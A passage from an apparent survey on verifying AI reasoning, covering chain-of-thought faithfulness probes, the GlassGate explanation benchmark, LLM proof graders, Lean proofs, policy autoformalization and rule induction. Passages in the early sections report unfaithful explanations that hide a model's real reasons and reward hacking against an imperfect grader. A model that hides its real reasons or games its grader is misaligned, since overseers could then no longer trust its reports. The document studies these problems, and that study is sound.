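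Researchers can sometimes predict whether a model will use a hint before it has written anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations. Probes applied before the first word of reasoning predicted hint use as well as a language model did after reading the entire chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning was complete did better than the language model.

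A model given a hint can copy the answer, though, and has no need to derive it. On a long calculation, a model may need its written intermediate results to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often continue to write reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. These findings are compatible if the difference depends on how hard the question is for the model. In that case, the hint experiments probably exaggerate the problem for hard questions. But a reader who sees only the finished text cannot tell whether the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer.

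Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, show that training can make a language model's explanations less faithful. Developers commonly tune these models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers according to human preferences. The reward model scores both the quality of the answer and whether the explanation is appropriate, for example free of bias. An acceptable explanation therefore earns a reward even if it hides an unacceptable reason.

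### Comparing stated reasons with exact ones

Nobody has a complete list of the reasons behind a language model's decisions, so hint tests can only detect influences that the researchers planted. GlassGate avoids this problem by asking models to explain the decisions of a small program whose reasons are known exactly. It therefore tests how accurately models explain the program, not how faithfully they report their own reasoning.

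The program decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as sending a file. It looks at ten features of the request and applies nine rules in order. One rule blocks any request that would send credentials to a public or unknown internet address by email, web or file transfer. Take a request that triggers only this rule:

```
tool                       email.send       part of the reason
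target domain              unknown.xyz      part of the reason
contains credentials       yes              part of the reason
contains personal data     yes              not part of it
previous violations        several          not part of it
```

An exact reason is a set of features that forces the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Here it consists of the first three features. The last two look suspicious but don't affect the decision, and the average blocked request has 3.55 such distractors. Since only 124,416 different requests are possible, a program can find every exact reason by checking every request.

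In the original study, about half of the features that models cited belonged to no exact reason. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of relevant features was roughly 0.50 to 0.54, and that frontier models did hardly better than a model with 14 billion parameters.

Models do better if they can experiment. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) didn't show models the rules but let them submit altered requests and ask whether a given set of features was sufficient, up to 30 times in total. A very simple method always succeeds here in ten queries. It starts with all ten features, tries removing each in turn, and leaves a feature out if the rest are still sufficient.

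With the same tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 found an exact reason in 58% of 120 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 50% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 16%. Sonnet's score is misleadingly low, because it ended 55 cases by replying in the wrong format and was right in 92% of the others. Adding an instruction to drop any unneeded feature raised Haiku's score to 75%. With this instruction, Haiku made no mistakes on 47 cases from three real access policies, most of them with fewer features. All these models ran without extended reasoning, so they might do better with stronger settings.

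The same paper reports results for Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on 2,000 written examples of the removal method. The model reached 92% on GlassGate but only 48% on the three real policies. On a policy with three features, it still made ten queries, the correct number in training. Like the family proofs of Gontier and colleagues, its output had the form of a general procedure but did not adapt to a problem of a different size.

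A stated reason can also be correct but incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing in the United States because it has too many assets and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough to disqualify it. A language model mentioned only the assets, but if the family reduced them and applied again, it would still be refused. Across 20 models, whether the stated reasons were correct predicted no better than chance whether acting on them could reverse a decision that had several reasons. The best models, however, usually gave enough of the reasons, and their advice was workable in 92% to 99% of such cases.

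A machine-checkable proof has the same limitation, since a valid derivation of the refusal from the asset rule doesn't mention the home either. But anyone who has the rules can compute every other derivation, which a reader can't do from a paragraph of prose alone.

### Can trained graders check prose instead?

Mathematicians have always checked proofs written in prose, so people or language models can arguably check machine-written proofs too. The evidence for automatic graders is fairly good. In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5's majority verdict over five runs matched the human label for 90.8% of 292 proofs, about as often as two human judges agreed when grading the same proof (90.4%).

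Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofGrader, which scores proofs from 0 to 7. It receives a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combines the scores from several runs of a language model. Its average error is 0.926 points. Luong and colleagues built a similar grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro for their benchmark, IMO-ProofBench. Its average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones.

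Agreement on single proofs depends heavily on what the grader has to work with:

| Grader | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two human judges | correct or incorrect | 90.4% |
| GPT-5, majority of five runs | correct or incorrect | 90.8% |
| Two human experts | within one point on a scale of 0 to 7 | 87.5% |
| o3 with reference solution and marking scheme | within one point of the experts | 76.5% |
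| o3 with neither | within one point of the experts | 49.5% |
| o3 with neither, IMO-level problems | same one of four categories | 54.0% |

The last row comes from a test by Luong and colleagues with 1,000 solutions, and no other model they tried was more accurate. This result is consistent with the correlation of 0.93. If a grader scores half of a model's proofs a point too high and the other half a point too low, the average is right even though every individual score is wrong. A high correlation shows that a grader can rank models, but not that a user can trust its verdict on one proof.

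The grading errors also follow patterns. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all six models that Ma and colleagues tested were too generous, by an average of 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o. The grader from Luong and colleagues sometimes overlooked serious logical errors and sometimes marked down correct solutions for being unusual. Models also have trouble recognizing their own mistakes. In tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were right for 91.6% of o3's proofs but only 79.4% of its own.

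Some of this will improve, and may have already, since the graders in the table are from 2025. But even a very high agreement rate differs from a guarantee, because the chance that an accepted proof is wrong also depends on how many wrong proofs the grader sees. From the rate at which the human judges agreed, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. Suppose a grader makes 5% errors in both directions:

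| Share of submitted proofs that are correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36%, as in the GPT-5 test | 34.2% | 3.2% | 9% |
| 5%, as on very hard problems | 4.75% | 4.75% | 50% |

The grader is equally good in both rows, but in the second an accepted proof is no more likely to be right than wrong. Agreement rates also can't reveal mistakes that both graders miss. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so some errors must have escaped both. The 5% estimate assumes that graders miss errors independently, but both are likely to miss a well-hidden one.

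Training a model on the grader's scores makes the problem worse, because it rewards whatever the grader wrongly accepts. Arunkumar and colleagues demonstrated this with explanations of decisions like GlassGate's, whose true quality they could compute. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, they trained a small model against a grader that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient. By the end, the grader's score was 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to cite too many features, in one case eight when three were sufficient. In ten further runs with other setups, the true score again ended up below that of models trained with the exact grader, though by less. The one run that used a language model as grader showed no measurable harm, so imperfect graders are not always exploitable. But Arunkumar and colleagues could tell this only by comparison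 with an exact grader, and none exists for proofs in ordinary language.

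## Can a language model get the same guarantee by writing in a formal language?

Graders of prose proofs make mistakes, and a model trained on a grader's scores can learn to exploit those mistakes. A language model can largely avoid both problems by writing its proof in a formal language, where a program can check every step. Most recent work of this kind uses Lean, which Tantow and colleagues also used to write their Datalog checker.

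### A proof in Lean

The derivation about ann and carl looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem ann_carl (Person : Type) (ann bob carl : Person)
    (parent grandparent : Person → Person → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ x y z, parent x y → parent y z → grandparent x z)
    (fact1 : parent ann bob) (fact2 : parent bob carl) :
    grandparent ann carl :=
  rule ann bob carl fact1 fact2
```

Everything before `:=` states that if the rule and the two facts hold, then ann is a grandparent of carl. The last line is the proof, which gives the rule its substitution and then its two premises. If the proof listed the two facts in the wrong order, Lean would report an error.

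Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts or rejects a proof by checking each step against a fixed logic and a few axioms. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

A language model can write such proofs by trial and error. It drafts Lean code, Lean reports any errors, and the model revises the code until Lean accepts it. As with MetaInduce's rule proposer, a bad guess wastes time but can't make an invalid proof pass. However, the finished code must not contain "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean provisionally accept a statement without a proof.

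### What language models proved in 2026

In the fall of 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, with proofs published in Lean. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 groups of results. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly beating the standard approximations is computationally hard for many optimization problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof that existed in Lean before any human understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the accompanying paper impossible to read without AI help.

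Only some of the results had Lean versions. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the three manuscripts that OpenAI later withdrew, out of 722 in the release, all lacked Lean proofs.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A day later, the non-profit organization that develops Lean had run the code through the checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. A shortened version has 300,000 lines, and an extremely compressed one has 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

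Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP. The theorem means that the permanent can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, although the determinant, which has almost the same formula, can. Both proofs have Lean versions, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers a much stronger guarantee than journals normally demand. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

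In mathematics, a language model can get the same guarantee as a rule learner, and on far harder problems than any in the earlier sections. The guarantee covers only the statement in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. Aaronson expects people to dismiss the proofs wherever the Lean version deviates slightly from the prose. For a famous conjecture, however, experts can read the formal statement and check that it matches the conjecture.

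### Agreed axioms and missing rules

A prover is given the axioms and a statement and only has to find a proof, whereas a rule learner has to find the rules before it can prove anything new.

| | Proving a theorem in Lean | Answering with learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Given | logic, axioms, definitions and the statement | background knowledge and examples |
| To find | a proof | the rules, then a proof |
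| An accepted proof shows that | the statement follows from the axioms | the answer follows from the facts and learned rules |
| A person still has to judge | the statement and its definitions | the facts and every rule the proof uses |

The grandparent theorem is proved in Lean, but the rule is one of its assumptions, so Lean would accept an equally valid proof from an absurd rule. Writing the proof in Lean therefore does not make a learned rule more likely to be true.

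The last row of the table explains much of the success in mathematics. Given the definitions in Lean's mathematical library, the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and if a proof ran to millions of lines, nobody would have to read them. Mathematicians also agreed on their axioms long ago. Medicine, lending and grammar have no such agreed axioms, so someone has to write the rules or learn them from examples, and then judge every one.

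Written policies can also be long. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a program that turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. To be sure of the translation, a person would have to check all of them.

### One sentence, two formal readings

Even a single sentence can be hard to translate. Suppose that a staff handbook says: "Employees who have served a year may take leave unless notice was given." Here are two ways to formalize it:

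```
Reading A    served(X) ∧ ¬notice(X)  →  leave(X)
Reading B    served(X)  →  ( leave(X) ↔ ¬notice(X) )
```

The sign ¬ means "not", and ↔ means "exactly when". Both readings allow leave for employees who have served a year and have not given notice. Only reading B forbids leave for employees who have given notice.

| Employee | What follows from A | What follows from B |
|---|---|---|
| two years' service, no notice | may take leave | may take leave |
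| two years' service, notice given | nothing | may not take leave |
| six months' service, no notice | nothing | nothing |

Ann has worked for two years and has given notice, and a chatbot tells her that she can't take leave. Under reading B, a checker accepts a proof of the refusal. Under reading A, no such proof exists, and her manager may be free to decide. If the company meant A, the checker has approved a refusal that the handbook doesn't support. Both formulas also leave unclear whether "notice" means that Ann resigned or that the company dismissed her.

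Reading B entails reading A, which helps when nobody knows which one the company meant. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) distinguishes two uses of a formula. The weaker formula, A, is safe for drawing conclusions about employees, because whatever follows from A also follows from B. To test whether the company's leave software obeys the handbook, it is safe to use the stronger formula, B, because software that satisfies B also satisfies A.

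Acar and Goldweber have a language model write several candidate formulas, and a solver works out which ones entail which. To find a formula that is safe to use as a test, they start from a strong candidate and move to weaker ones. At each step, a language model judges whether the extra cases the weaker formula allows still satisfy the original sentence. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly accepts these cases, because wrongly rejecting them just leaves a formula that is stricter than necessary.

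Experts judged the results for 20 security requirements from Amazon's cloud business. The method chose a safe formula in all 20 cases, while picking the most common formula gave an unsafe one in five. When the same model judged each candidate separately, without the ordering, it chose an unsafe formula in five cases and rejected every candidate in six others. Twenty cases is a small sample. In another 152, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but they may have missed others because they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged. The method still relies on a language model's judgments, although it makes them narrower.

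### Translating mathematical proofs step by step

Translation errors are common even in mathematics, which has precise definitions. The system in *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) translates students' proofs into Lean and then back into English, so that students can see how it interpreted each step. *LeanSide* tested the system in 23 sessions with students from a university linear algebra course. Experts found that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%).

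Translation was therefore least reliable on the steps that students most needed to have checked. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to swap a matrix's rows and columns before multiplying it. Lean rejects a product of matrices whose sizes don't match, so the translating model revised the statement until Lean accepted it, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake. Lean could then verify a step that the student had not written. Students who compared the English version with their own text recognized 83% of the unfaithful steps, but they sometimes overlooked one that the system had marked as verified.

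LeanSide also reported errors in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs. A rejection means only that the system found no proof of the translated step. LeanSide used fast models to keep waiting times short, and Guo and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce these false alarms.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to produce training data for a grader that reads ordinary prose. Claude models write each step of a proof in both English and Lean, without seeing Lean's output. If the fifth step is the first to fail Lean's check, the first four are labeled "correct" and the rest "incorrect". When another model audited a sample of the labels, it disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no mistake in 20 of 47 labeled incorrect.

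Many of these failures came from the Lean code rather than the mathematics. The model might, for example, apply a theorem in a form that Lean does not accept. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discarded the proofs that seemed to fail for such reasons, which were about a third of all failures. The auditor judged 77% to 93% of the failing steps in the discarded categories to be sound. It also judged 13 of 30 steps to be sound in each of the two largest categories they kept.

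Although some of the labels were wrong, a small model trained on them labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 test proofs, compared with 48.2% before training and 60.3% after the same training on human labels. But this model is a neural network, so its labels don't have Lean's guarantee.

### Amazon's checks on company policies

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide from the company's cloud division, gives this example of a rule:

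```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

Under the rule, full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether they are eligible, and the chatbot says yes. Language models translate the exchange into values for the three variables, and a solver confirms that the answer follows from the rule. The guide describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation "may contain errors". To reduce these errors, several models translate the text independently, and the user can require all of them to agree. The models could still all make the same mistake, such as misreading "unless".

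A "valid" verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which the service might mark as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

The company advertised the service in AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The announcement doesn't define this accuracy, but An and colleagues report a similar figure for what they call soundness:

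$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all answers checked}}$$

They tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents and ran each one three times, for 1,689 decisions. Most of the wrong answers were altered versions of correct ones, for example with a condition removed. Nobody had corrected the automatically translated policies. The table compares two settings of the service with two alternatives and with a hypothetical system that approves nothing:

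| Method | Answers approved | Wrong ones among them | Share of correct answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 179 | 10 (5.6%) | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Amazon, one translation | 344 | 27 (7.8%) | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 396 | 30 (7.6%) | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| LINC, an earlier system with a logic prover | 76 | 1 (1.3%) | 6.6% | 99.9% |
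| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

A method can score higher on soundness by approving fewer answers, as An and colleagues acknowledge. They chose this measure because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval, and a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. Someone who receives an approved answer faces a larger risk, since about one approval in 18 was wrong. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was only 42.4%. On this test, the formal method had only a slightly lower share of wrong approvals than plain language-model judges, and it approved fewer than half as many correct answers. If the solver's step is sound, the method's wrong approvals must come from the translation or from mistakes in the test's labels.

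Human corrections help. An and colleagues spent several hours revising the translation of an airline's refund policy. On 62 test cases, about a third of which they hadn't used during the revision, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. They found, for example, that the program had translated a rule and its exception as two contradictory rules. The policy first refuses refunds to passengers who did not take a flight that operated, and later allows them for passengers whom the airline denied boarding.

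People also need help to find such faults. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that computes which requests a formal access policy allows and describes them in readable form. On the hardest part of the user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93%.

### Do strong provers make rule induction unnecessary?

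A language model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would remove some of the need for rule learners where the rules already exist in writing. For example, a bank with a lending policy needs to translate it into a formal language rather than relearn it from past loans.

But a prover can only derive what its premises imply. From "jump twice → JUMP JUMP" and "walk twice → WALK WALK", it cannot prove "look twice → LOOK LOOK", because a language in which "look" is an exception would fit both examples. Something has to propose the general rule, which then has to be tested on further examples. A language model that proposes such rules, like those in ALBI, is doing rule induction by another method. It may make specialized search programs such as Popper unnecessary for some tasks, but the rules still have to be induced and may still be wrong. Defector makes a similar point about physics, where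 only experiments can decide between theories that are equally possible on paper.

Examples can help even when a written policy exists. *SCOPE* (2026) translates policies into programs and runs the programs on labeled cases. A language model receives the cases that a program got wrong and proposes a repair, which must not change the verdicts that were already right. For the handbook sentence, a few past decisions about employees who had given notice could show whether the company follows reading A or reading B. A proof from the sentence alone could not settle this.

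## What do learned rules cost in data, computation and accuracy?

Learning a whole set of rules usually takes more data than learning how to read one sentence in a handbook, for which a few past decisions may be enough. MetaInduce learned a tiny artificial language perfectly from 14 examples, but with 1,000 examples of Turkish words, it did much worse than an ordinary neural network trained on the same data.

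### Commands and logic puzzles

The tiny language is MiniSCAN, whose words are invented. Its examples include:

```
zup → YELLOW
lug fep → BLUE BLUE BLUE
dax kiki lug → BLUE RED
```

Yang and Deng report that MetaInduce found the seven rules behind an invented language and answered all ten test questions. In this language, "fep" means "three times", and "kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it. One of the test questions was "zup fep", although "zup" had appeared in training only on its own.

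SCAN has about 17,000 training examples, but MetaInduce used only the 400 shortest. It then scored 100% on four test sets, one of which consists of commands longer than those in the training data. The table shows how the weight λ⁺ affected the results on validation examples:

| λ⁺ | Rules learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 16 | 85.9% |
| 0.64 | 17 | 90.3% |
| 1.28 | 20 | 100% |
| 2.56, 5.12 and 10.24 | 20 | 100% |
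| infinite (the rules must fit every example) | 20 | 100% |

Each rule adds 1 to the loss. At λ⁺ = 0.32, a rule is therefore worth keeping only if at least four examples require it. At 0.64, two examples are enough, and at 1.28, one is enough. Presumably, very few of the 400 examples require the rules missing from the first two rows.

Besides the 400 examples, Yang and Deng used another 1,000 labeled ones to choose λ⁺. Far fewer would probably have been enough, since every value of λ⁺ from 1.28 upward gave the same result. Other systems had already reached 100% accuracy on SCAN and MiniSCAN, some with similar built-in assumptions about how the meaning of a command depends on its parts.

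On RuleTaker, the logic puzzles in English, MetaInduce trained on 10,000 examples, or 14% of the training data. Training took about 20 hours on a machine with four server processors and no GPU. The table compares MetaInduce's accuracy with ProofWriter's. Depth is the number of steps on the longest path through the proof.

| System | Longest proofs in training | No proof either way | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | All questions |
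|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | depth 3 or 5 (same figures) | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| MetaInduce | depth 3 | 99.4% | 100% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| MetaInduce | depth 5 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The candidate rules came from the dataset's reference proofs, so these figures do not measure what MetaInduce could learn from questions and answers alone. ProofWriter also trained on those proofs, which makes the comparison fair in that respect.

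The model in the second row consists of 79 rules with a total of 2,869 symbols, while ProofWriter has 11 billion parameters. This difference exaggerates the rules' advantage, because ProofWriter builds on T5, a general language model that already had most of those parameters before any training on the puzzles. The comparison also doesn't include a version of ProofWriter trained on the same 10,000 examples, so it shows that MetaInduce can work with 14% of the data but leaves open whether ProofWriter could too.

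On questions with no proof either way, MetaInduce gives the right answer by failing to find a proof. It gets 0.6% of these questions wrong in the table's second row, and each error must be a proof of something that doesn't follow from the text. A checker would accept all of these proofs, because the fault is in the learned rules.

### Word forms and their exceptions

The third test used real words in Spanish, Swahili and Turkish. Given a form such as *zarandeamos* (Spanish for "we shake"), the system has to produce the base form, *zarandear*, and tags such as "verb" and "plural". Each language had 1,000 training examples and three test sets of 100 words. One test set contained only past-tense forms and another only future-tense forms, although the training data had just eight of each. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of answers that are right with the share of right answers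 that the system finds:

| System | Spanish, past and future | Spanish, other | Swahili, past and future | Swahili, other | Turkish, past and future | Turkish, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (LSTM with attention) | 66 | 88 | 75 | 90 | 69 | 85 |
| MetaInduce | 55 | 82 | 81 | 86 | 53 | 71 |
| MetaInduce with soft matching | 66 | 84 | 80 | 85 | 53 | 70 |

MetaInduce was ahead of the network only on the past and future forms in Swahili. The test sets are small, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance, but the Turkish gaps of 14 and 16 points probably are not. The network was a standard baseline, not the best available method.

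A Spanish example shows why exceptions are hard for such a system. Many verb forms that end in "-amos" have a base form in "-ar", so a learner might arrive at this rule, in which every letter is a separate token:

```
[A] a m o s    ⊢   LEMMA [A] a r

c a n t a m o s    gives   c a n t a r     right ("to sing")
v a m o s          gives   v a r           wrong, it should be "ir" ("to go")
```

Adding a special rule for *vamos* provides the right answer but doesn't remove the wrong one, "var", because rules in MetaQNL can only add conclusions. The learner could avoid "var" by replacing the general rule with narrower ones, such as a rule for words in "-tamos", but the system then has no answer for a verb whose stem ends in a letter it hasn't seen.

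Yang and Deng found that the rules MetaInduce learned for Spanish were too narrow, so its answers were usually right but it missed many. In Swahili and Turkish, the rules had many exceptions. Turkish words can also carry a series of endings, which made the task harder. For example, *evlerimizde* ("in our houses") combines "house" with endings for the plural, "our" and "in". A system could remove these endings one at a time, but the setup allowed only one-step proofs, so a single rule had to handle the whole series.

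### How many rules there are to search

MetaInduce considers only rules that it can build from proposed examples. A learner like Popper has to search all the rules that the language bias allows, and it is possible to count them. Suppose there are r relations with two arguments each, and a rule may use up to v variables. Each argument can be any of the variables, so there are r·v² possible premises. If a rule may have up to m premises, the number of possible rule bodies (sets of premises) is:

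$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\binom{r\,v^{2}}{i}$$

This is part of a more general formula that Cropper and Morel prove for whole hypotheses. Here are some values:

| Relations | Variables | Maximum premises | Possible premises | Possible rule bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 45 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 160 | 27 million |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 250 | 161 million |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 320 | 434 million |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 160 | 22 billion |

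The first row is enough for the grandparent rule. Starting from the second row, adding one variable multiplies the number of bodies by 6, doubling the number of relations multiplies it by 16, and adding two premises multiplies it by more than 800. A hypothesis may also have several rules, and 27 million bodies form about 364 trillion pairs. In two of Cropper and Morel's first experiments, the spaces contained about 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ rules. A system that writes out every rule before it starts cannot handle the larger space.

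Many of the rules are duplicates or can't be useful, and recent work removes them. In *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming*, the example is a game in which players guess a hidden rule about structures made of pieces:

```
zendo(A) :- piece(A,B), size(B,C), blue(B), small(C)
zendo(A) :- piece(A,C), size(C,B), blue(C), small(B)
```

The two rules differ only in the names of B and C. The method removes the second because its premise piece(A,C) skips B, and no premise earlier in a fixed ordering contains B. This test always keeps at least one version of every rule, though it also keeps some duplicates. In the best cases, removing duplicates reduced the solving time from over an hour to 17 seconds.

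*Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* presents Shrinker, a program that examines the background knowledge before learning starts. If no number in it is both odd and even, Shrinker excludes every rule that requires both. If every odd number is an integer, it excludes rules that state both conditions, since one is redundant. With ten seconds of preparation, Popper was significantly faster on 178 of 419 tasks, by 20 minutes on average. One task went from ten hours to 33 seconds. Popper was slower on 18 tasks, by about a second, and there was no significant difference on the rest. Without Shrinker, Popper often reached its limit of 60 minutes.

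Better engineering can't remove the difficulty entirely. Deciding whether one rule subsumes another is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time on the worst inputs. Deciding whether one rule entails another is undecidable in general, which is one reason Popper uses subsumption instead. Even checking whether two rules differ only in their variable names is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, a problem for which no fast general method is known. Once a learner has a list of good rules, choosing the fewest that together cover all the positive examples is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. These are worst-case results. Rules with three or four premises are usually easy to compare, and the larger problem is then the number of candidates.

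### What the user has to supply

The user keeps the search manageable by supplying suitable background knowledge and a language bias, which takes work and some knowledge of the answer. In the earlier example of finding the last element of a list, whoever supplied the relation for reversing lists had already solved part of the problem. Supplying every relation that might help makes the search much larger, since doubling the number of relations multiplies the number of possible rule bodies with up to four premises by about 16.

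Some systems demand more than the declarations and size limits that Popper needs. Metagol, the system behind ILP-CoT, requires templates that give the exact form of a rule, for example:

```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)
```

The grandparent rule has this form, with "parent" for both Q and R. Templates greatly reduce the search, but Cropper and Morel call choosing them the major problem with this approach.

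### Wrong labels and wrong facts

According to Evans and Grefenstette, the main disadvantage of traditional ILP was that it could not handle errors in the data. That is no longer true of errors in the labels. Newer versions of Popper use a principle called minimum description length, which in its simplest form minimizes this cost:

$$\text{cost} = \text{size of the rules} + \text{positive examples missed} + \text{negative examples covered}$$

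Suppose someone has wrongly listed Ann as the grandparent of her son Bob. The usual grandparent rule has one conclusion and two premises, so its size is 3. It misses this one example, so its size plus errors is 4. Covering the example would require a second rule with at least one conclusion and one premise, which would raise the total to 5 or more. The learner minimizes this total, so it ignores the wrong label.

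Tolerating errors slows the search because a single failure is no longer enough to rule out other hypotheses. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) introduced an early version of Popper for noisy data and found it less efficient than the original on data without errors. The later system that Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues describe in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (2024) can also learn recursive programs and handles moderate amounts of noise.

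The same cost function also makes the learner discard real exceptions if they are rare. A rule of size 4 lowers the cost only if it corrects at least five errors, so the learner treats a real pattern with three examples as noise. With MetaInduce's setting of λ⁺ = 1.28, by contrast, a single example is enough to justify its own rule. This works on SCAN because all its labels are correct, but the learner would memorize any wrong label.

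*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses a related measure and reports significantly better results than the description-length methods on tasks that include game playing and drug design. Its method can also learn from positive examples alone. Popper had only positive examples when it found a coincidental rule for the pointer analysis.

Errors in the background knowledge are harder to handle. Shrinker, for example, assumes that every fact it is given is correct and that every missing fact is false. The Shrinker paper describes noisy background knowledge as an open challenge. This matters whenever a program extracts the facts from text or images.

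*World2Rules* (2026), which learns safety rules for aviation, deals with such errors by discarding data. It runs Popper on pairs of examples, each with one report of a violation and one observation of normal operation, and drops any pair for which Popper finds no rule. It then merges the remaining pairs one by one. If no set of rules fits all the merged examples perfectly, it removes examples from the newest pair until one does. This should remove many extraction errors, but it can also remove an accurate report of an unusual violation, because that may not fit the rules either.

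### Large datasets

The bottleneck in MetaInduce is anti-unification, which compares rules in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of rules. If running time grew with the square of the number of examples, the 20 hours for 10,000 examples would become about 23 years for a million.

Other learners that generalize from specific examples have similar trouble. *Inductive First-Order Formula Synthesis by ASP* (2026), which presents a system for learning formulas that always hold while a program runs, notes that two earlier systems of this type usually generalize from fewer than ten examples at a time. Systems that start from general formulas and narrow them, including the paper's own, can use thousands.

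Knowledge graphs may contain millions of facts, and programs such as AMIE+ and AnyBURL search them for rules. AnyBURL, for instance, picks random paths through the graph and generalizes them. These programs look for short rules one at a time rather than for a complete hypothesis, and usually handle only relations with one or two arguments. They judge a rule by its confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{conclusions of the rule that are already in the graph}}{\text{all conclusions of the rule}}$$

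If a rule gives 100 conclusions and the graph contains 60 of them, its confidence is 0.6. The other 40 may be mistakes, or they may be true facts missing from the graph, which are what the user hopes to find. For this reason, rule miners, unlike ILP systems, usually don't treat missing facts as false. A proof that uses this rule is still valid, but its conclusion is only a reasonable guess.

Neural networks often predict missing facts more accurately than rules do, according to the summary of earlier work in *Rule-Guided Graph Neural Networks for Explainable Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The faithful versions of Neural LP and DRUM, whose rules match the network exactly, also performed worse than other graph networks. Rules that explain a network can also be poor. For example, researchers extracted from one network the rule that if team Y plays against team X,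 then X is also known as Y.

Wang and colleagues try to narrow the gap by measuring the confidence of simple rules on the graph, then using those rules to train a network. In a network with no negative weights, a single weight can correspond to a rule such as "if Y plays in X, then X has member Y". Training penalizes the network if that weight is lower than the rule's confidence, and afterward a program can read the rules directly from the weights. This network predicted missing facts better than other rule miners and explainable graph networks, though not necessarily better than every network. It can represent only very short rules.

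### When do rules need less data?

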